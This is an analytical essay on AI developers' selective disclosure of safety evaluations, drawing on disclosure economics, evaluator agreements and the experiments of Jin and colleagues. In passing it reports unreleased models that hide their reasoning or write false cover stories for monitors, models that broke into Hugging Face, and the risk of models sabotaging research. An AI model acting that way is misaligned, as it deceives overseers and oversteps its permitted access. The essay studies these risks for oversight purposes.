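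Even honest firms may choose uninformative tests. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who choose both how to test an asset and whether to reveal the result. It predicts that simple pass-or-fail certificates will dominate such a market, and finds that raising the standard for a pass would give buyers better information while reducing spending on tests. An AI regulator could likewise set the passing threshold itself instead of leaving it to the developer's safety framework.

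Someone also has to check that the tests take place. Dahm and colleagues note that drug companies don't always carry out the studies they promised regulators at approval, and suggest that an agency might fine firms for failing to test as well as for hiding results. That would remove some of the advantage firms gain by not testing. For AI, though, the agency would need people who could tell a serious attempt to find a danger from a token one, and they would have to examine how the developer ran the test as well as what it published.

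## Whether outsiders can check what developers report

Unraveling requires evidence that a developer can withhold but can't fake. Suppose a developer announces that its new model refused 98% of requests for help with chemical weapons. Readers are likely to believe the figure, and also to assume that the developer has no worse unpublished results and that a model with this score is safe to release. Both assumptions can be false even if the developer reported the 98% honestly.

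Outsiders can often check the reported score. Once the model is on sale, any researcher can send it similar requests and expose a developer that made up its result. But nobody can tell from using a model whether its developer also ran a harder test and left it out of the report. To judge whether the score means the model is safe, a reader also needs to know how the test worked and how hard the testers tried to get round the refusals. The buyer in Grossman's example didn't need this kind of background, because he could learn everything he wanted to know by counting the apples in the box.

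### Picking the best run

Suppose a model passes a safety test half the time and its developer runs the test five times. The model has a 97% chance of passing at least once. The developer can publish one pass and leave out the other runs. Its statement would be true, and an auditor who saw only the record of that run would confirm it.

How much readers can learn from a pass depends on how the developer picked it. Suppose readers think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe model passes 90% of the time and a dangerous one 50% of the time.

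| What the developer publishes | Chance that a safe model produces it | Chance that a dangerous model produces it | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass from the only run | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| A pass picked from five runs | Over 99.9% | 97% | 51% |
| Five passes in five runs | 59% | 3% | 95% |

A pass picked from five runs is almost no evidence that a model is safe, because nearly every model can produce one. Readers who know there were five runs can assume that the developer would have published any other passes, and so treat the result as one pass and four failures. That leaves less than a 1% chance that the model is safe. If readers don't know how many runs there were, the developer can appear to have run the test only once. This is Dye's problem again, except that readers are unsure how many results the developer has, not whether it has any.

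A developer can also try several question wordings, scoring methods or versions of the model, often for good reasons. It could make its results more convincing by announcing beforehand how many runs it will do and how it will combine them.

Developers hope their models will fail tests of dangerous abilities, and even complete results from these tests can be misleading. A model that succeeds at a harmful task in 10% of attempts looks fairly harmless, but a criminal who can recognise a success and tries 50 times has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one.

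### Results before and after safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report test results both with and without safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what gets through. Tests without these safeguards show what a model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the model, while tests with them show what an ordinary user could get out of it.

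Bowen and colleagues reviewed what six companies had published about models mostly from 2024, and found that companies rarely reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI came closest, with detailed comparisons for its o1 model. Google published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and said the model refused more often than earlier ones but gave no rate. At the time, Google also let customers retrain Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked, which Bowen and colleagues thought made its safeguards trivial to remove.

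Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude models, but didn't report how often these versions still refused or how well the finished models' safeguards worked. Meta described its chemical and biological tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, writing that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", and readers couldn't tell which version of the model it had tested. Alibaba published a brief test of refusals for Qwen-2, and DeepSeek published no safety tests at all for DeepSeek-V3. Independent testers could not fill most of these gaps, because they usually had access only to finished models.

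Bowen and colleagues then tested four models. They had no versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. These were relevant to weapons but mild enough that models almost never refused to answer. To test the safeguards, they rewrote the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these requests, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10–15%.

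GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on chemical knowledge, while Claude scored 55% and Gemini 45%. Readers would need to see refusals as well as these scores to compare how dangerous the models are. GPT-4o was far more willing to help than o1, despite their similar scores. o1 and Gemini did about the same on refusals, but o1 would be much more useful to anyone who got past its safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues present these results as an illustration, not a definitive assessment of the models. With 39 requests, the difference between 10% and 15% is about two answers. Their review also can't show that companies were hiding bad news, since some may never have run the missing tests. But it shows that readers could not have worked out how dangerous most of these models were, even if they believed every published figure.

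### Pass marks that developers choose

Bowen and colleagues would accept, at a minimum, public reports that state only whether a model crossed a given danger threshold. DeMarzo and colleagues explain why sellers who design their own tests often reveal only whether the product passed, and why they set the pass mark too low.

In one model, a seller picks a test before knowing how good its product is. The test may produce no usable result, so a seller with a bad result can pretend it got none. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller shows them the result.

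Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer's test has a 75% chance of working. If the test gives an exact safety score, the developer again publishes any score above 33.3, and outsiders estimate a silent developer's score at 33.3.

Now suppose the test shows only whether the score is above 33.3. Half of developers still publish, and outsiders still estimate the silent half at 33.3. They estimate every developer that passes at 66.7, the average for that group. An exact score would raise the estimate for a developer with a 90 and lower it for one with a 40, but a developer choosing between the tests doesn't yet know its score. Outsiders' estimate of it will average 50 with either test, so it will choose the pass/fail version if that is even slightly cheaper or more likely to work.

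A pass mark above 33.3 would not last. Suppose outsiders expect developers to use a pass mark of 60, so they rate those that pass at 80 and silent ones at 37. A developer that secretly uses 33.3 instead will pass half the time, not 30%. Outsiders will rate it at 66.7 if it passes and still at 37 if it stays silent, so its average rating is 52, compared with 50 if it had kept to 60. Once outsiders realise this, they stop expecting a pass mark of 60. A developer gains nothing by going below 33.3, because a pass would then earn too low a rating.

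Outsiders would learn more if the pass mark were higher. A developer that scores 35 is more like those that failed than the other passes, which average about 67, yet it gets the same certificate as one that scores 95. In this example, a pass mark of 33.3 removes a third of outsiders' uncertainty, measured by the variance of the scores. A pass mark of 58 would remove 46%, the most any pass mark could. Reporting exact scores would remove 56%, even though developers would still hide the low ones.

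DeMarzo and colleagues also considered sellers that know something about their product before testing it, as AI developers usually do. In one outcome, sellers that expect to do well choose harder tests to distinguish themselves, so a strict pass mark is a good sign. Sellers choose easier tests if they have more to lose from a low estimate than to gain from a high one.

The theory doesn't fit safety frameworks perfectly, because a developer usually publishes its danger thresholds in advance. If outsiders know which test a developer ran even when it publishes no result, the developer can't gain by secretly switching to an easier one. But a framework may name a danger threshold without fixing how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use or how hard the testers must try to bring out its abilities. A developer can make the test easier by changing any of these without changing the published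 threshold.

Reporting only whether a result passed a threshold also hides how close it came. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the company's central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was accurate if its estimate was right, but it would have been just as accurate for a speed-up of 1.2.

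In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders without access to the private version of the risk report would have had little basis for raising that doubt.

### How evaluators check a claim

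METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the company's work or its customers'. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the uncut report, a critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached a danger threshold. METR then interviewed key employees.

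METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions on which METR's conclusions would depend, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. A company can mislead the public by leaving something out, but it can't hide that information from an evaluator who asks about it directly without refusing to answer or lying. Kolt and colleagues' proposals for reporting to governments would have a similar effect if officials could ask follow-up questions.

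Most of METR's criticisms concerned what the evidence meant. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought the model might have simple bad motives that it never needed to spell out. Anthropic had also noted that Opus 4 was easy to trick into breaking its rules, and took this as a sign that it couldn't carry out complicated plans. METR considered this almost no evidence. An early draft of METR's review listed six significant problems, but the published version listed three, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

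Evaluators who see only the finished model miss anything that went wrong earlier. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Test results are also weaker evidence when a model suspects that it is being tested. An evaluator with access to training records and to the model's activity inside the company can check the test results against them.

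### What evaluators may publish

Outsiders benefit from evaluations only if evaluators can tell them what they found. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to reveal its findings outside the companies. It did not consider that work an audit. By early 2026, METR could publish much more. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could assure readers that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

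The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2026 give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and it encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. According to Anthropic's announcement, the company cannot veto what METR publishes. It can make METR remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built, but METR can tell readers whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

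OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the four evaluators the company took on, each with a defined task: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, while Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their arrangements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

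| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports | Transluce publishes, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
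| What the company may cut | Information in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may reveal about cuts | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. A delay could give the company time to fix a weakness before criminals learn of it, but it could also postpone bad news until after a launch.

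Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators, but thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange broader access for a second assessment in early 2027.

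The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most important restriction in Transluce's agreement, because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce will see at least one of them. If it finds that the model deceives its users, it can't tell the public, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the uncut report. Transluce would have to stay silent whatever it found, so readers can't infer anything about the model from its silence.

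Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can reveal the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Even Anthropic's more generous terms let the company remove a great deal. METR reported that, for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the categories in the October announcement. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing the protected information. It also said much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't assume they would have reached METR's conclusions from the same material.

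Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment for the work, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR is funded by donations but accepts model access and free usage from AI companies. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, and that Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. A developer that pays its evaluator can replace one it finds too harsh, and outsiders may not learn why.

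Legislators, like the public, have not been able to see what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text. The company refused on 4 December 2026, again saying that disclosure would benefit other developers. Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but saw no reason to withhold them from a committee that would keep them confidential. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

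## What developers keep to themselves and what publishing would cost them

When Anthropic refused Byrne's request, everyone involved knew the missing text existed, because METR had told readers about the cuts. Outsiders are usually less certain that a developer is withholding something. How much they can infer from its silence depends on the disclosure cost, c, and the informed probability, p, which is how likely they think it is that the developer has a result. Nobody has measured p or c for AI companies, but recent events give a rough idea of both.

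### How sure outsiders can be

Outsiders can be nearly certain that Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models than the ones they sell, because both companies have shown what the stronger models can do. As Mills points out, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Outsiders learned less flattering things about unreleased models from people who spoke to reporters. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

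After that report, p is close to 1 for the broad claim that both companies have worrying results about their internal models, but much lower for any particular result. Suppose outsiders know that an internal model exists, and think there is a 70% chance that its developer has run a certain sabotage test on it and an 80% chance that such a test would give a clear answer. Then p is 0.56, and outsiders estimate a silent developer's score at 40, only 10 points lower than if they ignored its silence. In this example, about a third of silent developers are hiding a bad result.

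A public incident removes most of this doubt. Once OpenAI admitted that its models broke into Hugging Face, everyone knew it had records of what went wrong. The following month it reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened at companies across the industry, including his own. Readers who believe him should raise p for every developer, including those that have reported nothing.

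A developer can publish long reports and still leave information out. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in an essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Developers also leave research findings unpublished, often for mundane reasons, since a busy team may not have time to write them up. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff and concludes that the leading companies keep some safety research to themselves, though the reasons are much less certain. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk, but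 a current researcher thought OpenAI published most of its work on the subject. Because these accounts are so mixed, outsiders can't infer much from the absence of a paper.

Outsiders may soon have even less information. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects companies to hold their best models back for longer. Releasing a model requires filters, product design and legal review, and this work doesn't help to build the next model. A company that thinks it is close to superintelligence will also care less about this year's sales. Patel would forbid companies to use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. His main concerns are safety and the concentration of power, but the rule would also give important internal models a release date, so outsiders would know when to expect a system card.

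### What a promise to test changes

Suppose a developer has said only that it takes sabotage seriously, and outsiders think there is a 50% chance that it has a test result. Developers then promise to run a named sabotage test on every new model before their staff start using it widely. If outsiders trust the promise, that probability, p, might rise to 0.96, and their estimate of a silent developer would fall from 41 to 17. Silence would become much more damaging, even though nobody had published anything new about any model.

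A promise also costs the developer something. If publishing costs 10 whatever the result, a developer will publish 24% of the time when p is 0.5 and 68% of the time when p is 0.96. Outsiders' estimates average 50 in both cases, so the extra publishing brings the developer no average gain. Before it knows any results, it can expect to lose about 4 units by making the promise. This expected loss may be one reason safety frameworks are often vague.

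The promise has to cover internal models and set a deadline, because otherwise a missing result may just be late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that companies should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, since someone could steal a model, or the model could sabotage research, long before its release. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment stress tests before it made Claude Mythos Preview widely available to staff. They want developers to report on internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changes significantly. Outsiders would know when a 90-day report was overdue, but not when a change in use required an earlier one.

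Published danger thresholds can similarly give readers a specific result to ask about. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's already public "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The announcement may also have been easy to make, because investors could take it as proof of skill.

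### Costs that arise whatever the result

The formula for the publishing threshold assumes that the cost of publishing, c, is the same for good and bad results. That is true of only some of the costs AI companies face.

| Cost | If the result is good | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Much the same | Much the same |
| Trade secrets | Depends on how much the report reveals about methods | The same |
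| Help to rivals | Rivals can copy a safeguard that works | Rivals can avoid a mistake |
| Lawsuits | Little or nothing | Victims gain evidence |
| Regulatory attention | Little, and possibly a benefit | Investigations or delays |
| Help to attackers | Some, if the report describes safeguards | More, if it reveals a weakness |

Staff time is probably a small part of the total cost of publishing. Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate it, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting system. After that, a company that already writes system cards could reuse much of the material.

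Trade secrets matter more. A report on how much computing power a company gives its internal models could reveal its research plans, or alert rivals to a new training run well before the model's release. Companies can reduce this risk by publishing summaries instead of full reports or by waiting a few months to publish.

Suppose a developer gains $1 million for each point outsiders add to their estimate of its safety score, and publishing a full report would cost it $20 million in lost secrets. Only developers scoring above 40 will publish. If a summary without the training methods costs $5 million and still proves the score, the threshold falls to 10. Letting developers omit some details can therefore lead them to publish more bad results than asking for full reports would, provided someone can confirm that the omissions don't change the conclusion.

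Whether a company loses by helping rivals depends on what it wants. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a company might keep a safety technique to itself so that it is known as the only safe developer. It cites interviews from the self-driving car industry, where companies withhold crash data partly because they regard safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes the opposite hope, that other companies will adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. When new recruits have joined because of a responsible practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in it.

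If Amodei is right, a developer that publishes a safety method can gain at least as much as it loses. The same reasoning doesn't apply to methods for building more capable models, which Anthropic cut from METR's report.

Companies can also limit what rivals do with shared information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has run an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from attackers and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum credits the agreement with concrete improvements at member companies. The agreement makes warning a rival less risky, but it doesn't help customers interpret a company's silence, because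 the public doesn't get the same information.

### Costs that arise when the news is bad

Suppose a victim could win $100 million from a developer by proving that it knew about a danger. The victim has a 20% chance of finding proof without the developer's help, and a 70% chance if the developer has published test results that show the danger. Publishing those results therefore costs the developer $50 million on average, while publishing good results costs nothing.

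When publishing is costly only for bad results, a different set of results stays hidden. Suppose publishing costs 20 units, but only for scores below 30. Every developer at 30 or above publishes, so outsiders assume the silent ones average 15. Even a developer with a 29 would gain only 14 by publishing, less than the cost of 20, so it stays silent. If every result cost 20 to publish, developers with scores up to 40 would stay silent. A cost that falls only on bad results therefore leaves fewer developers silent, and outsiders can be surer that each of them is hiding something alarming.

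A regulator that can act on suspicion might use that inference to restrict every silent developer as though each had published a score below 30. Developers would then gain nothing by staying silent, and one with a score of 29 would do better to publish. A court can't do this, and neither can a regulator that has to prove the danger before acting.

Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary and regulators the details. They admit that this protects a company from public embarrassment but not from a regulator who objects to the details. The Frontier Model Forum worries that companies will give fewer voluntary warnings if telling others about a near miss can trigger a formal duty to report it.

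Some of the help a report gives attackers doesn't depend on its findings, since even a favourable report may explain how a monitoring system works. But a criminal learns much less from reading that nobody could get past a filter than from reading a phrase that got past it. Charnock and colleagues think it is safer for companies to discuss how they train models to behave well than to describe the systems that catch misbehaviour.

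If a developer published the details of a weakness, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The developer might therefore be right to withhold those details even if publishing them would not hurt the company itself, so outsiders can't assume that every such omission is meant to protect the company.

### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The government had already referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December.

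The public learned that the weaknesses exist, that they lie in the underlying mathematics and that they are not an immediate threat. It also learned that the solution is to move to newer "post-quantum" standards that rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

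In July, Anthropic had been much more open about two other attacks, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other was on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so a detailed account didn't help criminals break into anything. METR had recommended this sort of distinction in 2025, comparing dangerous AI capabilities to newly found software flaws, which responsible researchers don't always announce at once.

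Even an announcement without details can help attackers. Suppose a criminal group could spend $5 million looking for a flaw worth $20 million to it. The search isn't worthwhile if the group thinks it has a 10% chance of success, but it becomes worthwhile if the announcement raises that estimate to 50%. The companies' reassurances also narrow the search, because they rule out the post-quantum standards and any connection with Anthropic's recent papers on lattice-based cryptography. But the announcement also gave banks and other operators more reason to hurry.

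Grossman's advice to assume the worst of a vague claim doesn't work well here. Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to withhold their methods whether the weaknesses were slight or severe, so readers can't tell from the omission how serious the weaknesses are. Readers have to rely on the companies, and on a government that knows more than it has published.

The case is also a poor guide to how either company would handle bad news about itself. Neither company was to blame for the weaknesses, and finding them was impressive. Each knew that the government and a competitor had similar information, so neither could expect to keep the discovery secret for long. A company that alone knew its model was deceiving staff would be in a very different position.

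The statement does change what outsiders can assume about future models. Both companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which raises p for each new one. But silence could still mean that the tests found nothing or that the company and the government agreed to wait. Without the dates of these discoveries, outsiders can't tell how long such a wait might last.

### Whether disclosure speeds up a race

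Publishing can also push competitors to move faster. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one company reveals that it has shifted a lot of computing power to its own AI research, competitors may feel they have to do the same. If the companies then cut corners on safety, the public bears part of the harm.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines when this happens. In its model, two states race to build a powerful military technology. Each has a given level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety means slower progress. The winner then uses the technology. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that harms both states.

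Knowing a rival's capability can make a race between two AI developers safer or more dangerous. If they find that they are far apart in capability, they compete less and can be more careful. If they find that they are close, each is tempted to sacrifice safety to get ahead.

Whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, m, which is how reliably a small lead wins the race. If one side is ahead by d after subtracting what each gives up for safety, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)). With a lead of 0.1, that chance is 52% when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. In their main simulation, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher.

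The danger is greatest when the more capable side always wins. Suppose each side minds losing almost as much as a disaster, with "enmity" at 0.9 out of 1. If both know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by 0.9, up to 1. A lead of 0.45 gives a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 gives a 90% chance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give up the race. The Americans believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 missiles, and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate information might have prevented the build-up. But the launch of Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up its programme to catch up. These examples fit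 the model, but historians could explain either without it.

In a summary for readers interested in AI, Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that revealing capabilities is better than hiding them unless the race is highly decisive, and warned against relying too heavily on any one theoretical model. They noted that leading AI companies were publishing their capabilities while still investing in safety. This may be less reassuring now. Amodei writes that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has drastically sped up progress since the summer of 2026. If a small lead helps a company build its next AI model sooner, and that model extends the lead, the race becomes more decisive.

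*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) casts some doubt on the idea that a side will relax when it knows it is far behind, because it reports the opposite tendency. Emery-Xu and colleagues also take the available information as given, whereas companies choose what to reveal. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) cites research on patent races in which firms publish progress to look strong or to make cautious rivals drop out. A company may therefore advertise a big lead but keep quiet about a narrow one.

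All this concerns the capabilities of a company's models, not their safety. Rivals learn little about how fast a developer is moving from news that its model lies to testers, so fear of a race is a much better reason to withhold research speeds than to withhold safety failures. News of danger could even slow rivals down, although *Racing to Ruin* (2026) suggests that this depends on the kind of danger reported. In a version of the paper's model where firms remain exposed to the risk after they stop advancing, they hold back only if going further would increase the risk, so a high but steady risk doesn't stop the race. A developer that wanted its rivals to slow down would therefore need to publish evidence about how much more dangerous the next model was likely to be.

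## Whether audiences treat silence as bad news

Even if publishing were free and everyone knew that a developer had a result, unraveling would still require the audience to be suspicious of silence. Economists have looked for this suspicion in laboratory experiments and in the markets for films, business degrees, salad dressing and restaurant meals. People usually treat silence as a bad sign, but they often underestimate how bad the withheld information is.

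### A guessing game

The most direct test is an experiment by Jin and colleagues, published in its final form in 2021. They brought 324 people, mostly undergraduates, into a Harvard laboratory and paired them anonymously for 45 rounds. In each round, one member of each pair, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. Everyone knew these rules and knew that a blank screen meant the sender had chosen to say nothing.

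A sender with a 2 earned about 17 points by reporting it if the receiver guessed 2. Hiding it earned the sender about 38 points if the receiver guessed 2.5, but lost 29 if the receiver guessed 1. If everyone had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, senders would have reported every number above 1, and receivers would have guessed 1 when a sender stayed silent.

Senders reported about 95% of 4s and 5s and 81% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. They earned more by hiding a 2 than by reporting it, because receivers guessed too high. In sessions where players kept the same role and got no feedback, the hidden numbers averaged 1.73 and receivers guessed 2.24. A receiver who treated silence as uninformative would have guessed 3, so these receivers did treat it as bad news, but they lowered their guesses only about 60% as much as they should have.

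After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked players what they thought the others had done. Senders estimated that receivers' average guess after silence was 2.27, which was almost exactly right. Receivers were less accurate about senders. They thought senders had reported 27% of 2s, when the true figure was 42%, so they overestimated how many 2s were among the hidden numbers. In sessions where players switched roles, many who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders were still too trusting as receivers.

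Small stakes don't explain the mistake. Some players made one more decision for ten times the money, and receivers still lost about 9% of what the best guess would have earned them, much as before. The pattern also held when Jin and colleagues ran the game with numbers from 1 to 10. The hidden numbers averaged 2.6, but receivers' guesses averaged 3.4.

Some earlier experiments had supported the theory better. Jin and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in which several buyers bid for an item whose quality the seller could reveal. Both prices and disclosure unraveled as predicted. The market for an AI company's shares may be closer to that auction, since investors compete to buy them, while a customer deciding whether to subscribe to a chatbot is more like the lone receiver.

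Even a small share of trusting people in the audience can let developers hide a lot of bad news. Suppose disclosure is free and everyone knows that developers have tested their models. A share k of the audience reads nothing into silence and puts a silent developer at 50. The rest reason perfectly and put a silent developer at T/2, where T is again the lowest published score. The audience's average estimate is 50k + (1 − k)T/2. Setting this equal to T gives T = 100k/(1 + k).

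If a tenth of the audience is naive, developers hide scores below 9. If half is naive, they hide scores below 33. They would also hide scores below 33 if the whole audience were perfectly rational but believed there was only a 75% chance that they had run the test.

### Learning from mistakes

Jin and colleagues ran three versions of the game to see what would make receivers more sceptical. In the first, players kept the same role throughout and got no feedback after each round. In the second, they switched roles at random but still got no feedback. In the third, they switched roles and saw the true number after every round, even when the sender had hidden it.

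| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Share of 2s reported, all rounds | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Average hidden number, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average guess after silence, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Feedback made players much better at guessing what others hid, but having hidden numbers themselves helped little. Receivers who learned they had guessed too high guessed lower the next time, and by the last 15 rounds their guesses were almost exactly right on average. Senders then had less to gain from silence. In the last five rounds they reported every 3 and two-thirds of 2s, so the game came close to full unraveling.

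General information about senders' habits didn't have the same effect. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed the players who had switched roles how often senders had reported and hidden each number, then had them play five more rounds. Receivers could have used these figures to work out what silence usually meant, but their average guess after silence rose slightly, from 2.13 to 2.17 among players who had received no feedback and from 1.43 to 1.61 among those who had. Neither change was statistically significant.

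Jin and colleagues conclude that voluntary disclosure should work best for qualities that buyers discover soon after a purchase, such as whether a cereal is crunchy, and less well for the fat in a salad dressing or the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. By the same reasoning, a customer who ignores a missing section on reliability in a coding agent's system card may find out within a week what the developer left out, but will probably never find out what it left out about biological weapons.

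Suppose each silent developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, while customers believe the chance is 1 in 10,000. The chance that 50 such models cause no catastrophe is 95%, compared with 99.5% if the customers were right. Fifty uneventful releases therefore give customers almost no evidence that they are wrong, and may make them more confident, whereas a receiver in the experiment who guessed too high found out within moments.

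Leaks and near misses can supply some of the missing feedback. After the breach at Hugging Face, readers could go back to OpenAI's earlier publications and see what they hadn't mentioned. But such comparisons are rare, and each concerns one company and one kind of danger, whereas the players in the experiment got a correction every round.

### Films without reviews

Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release. When they don't, the industry calls it a cold opening. Filmgoers can notice the lack of reviews, and the studio has seen the film, so the conditions for unraveling look good.

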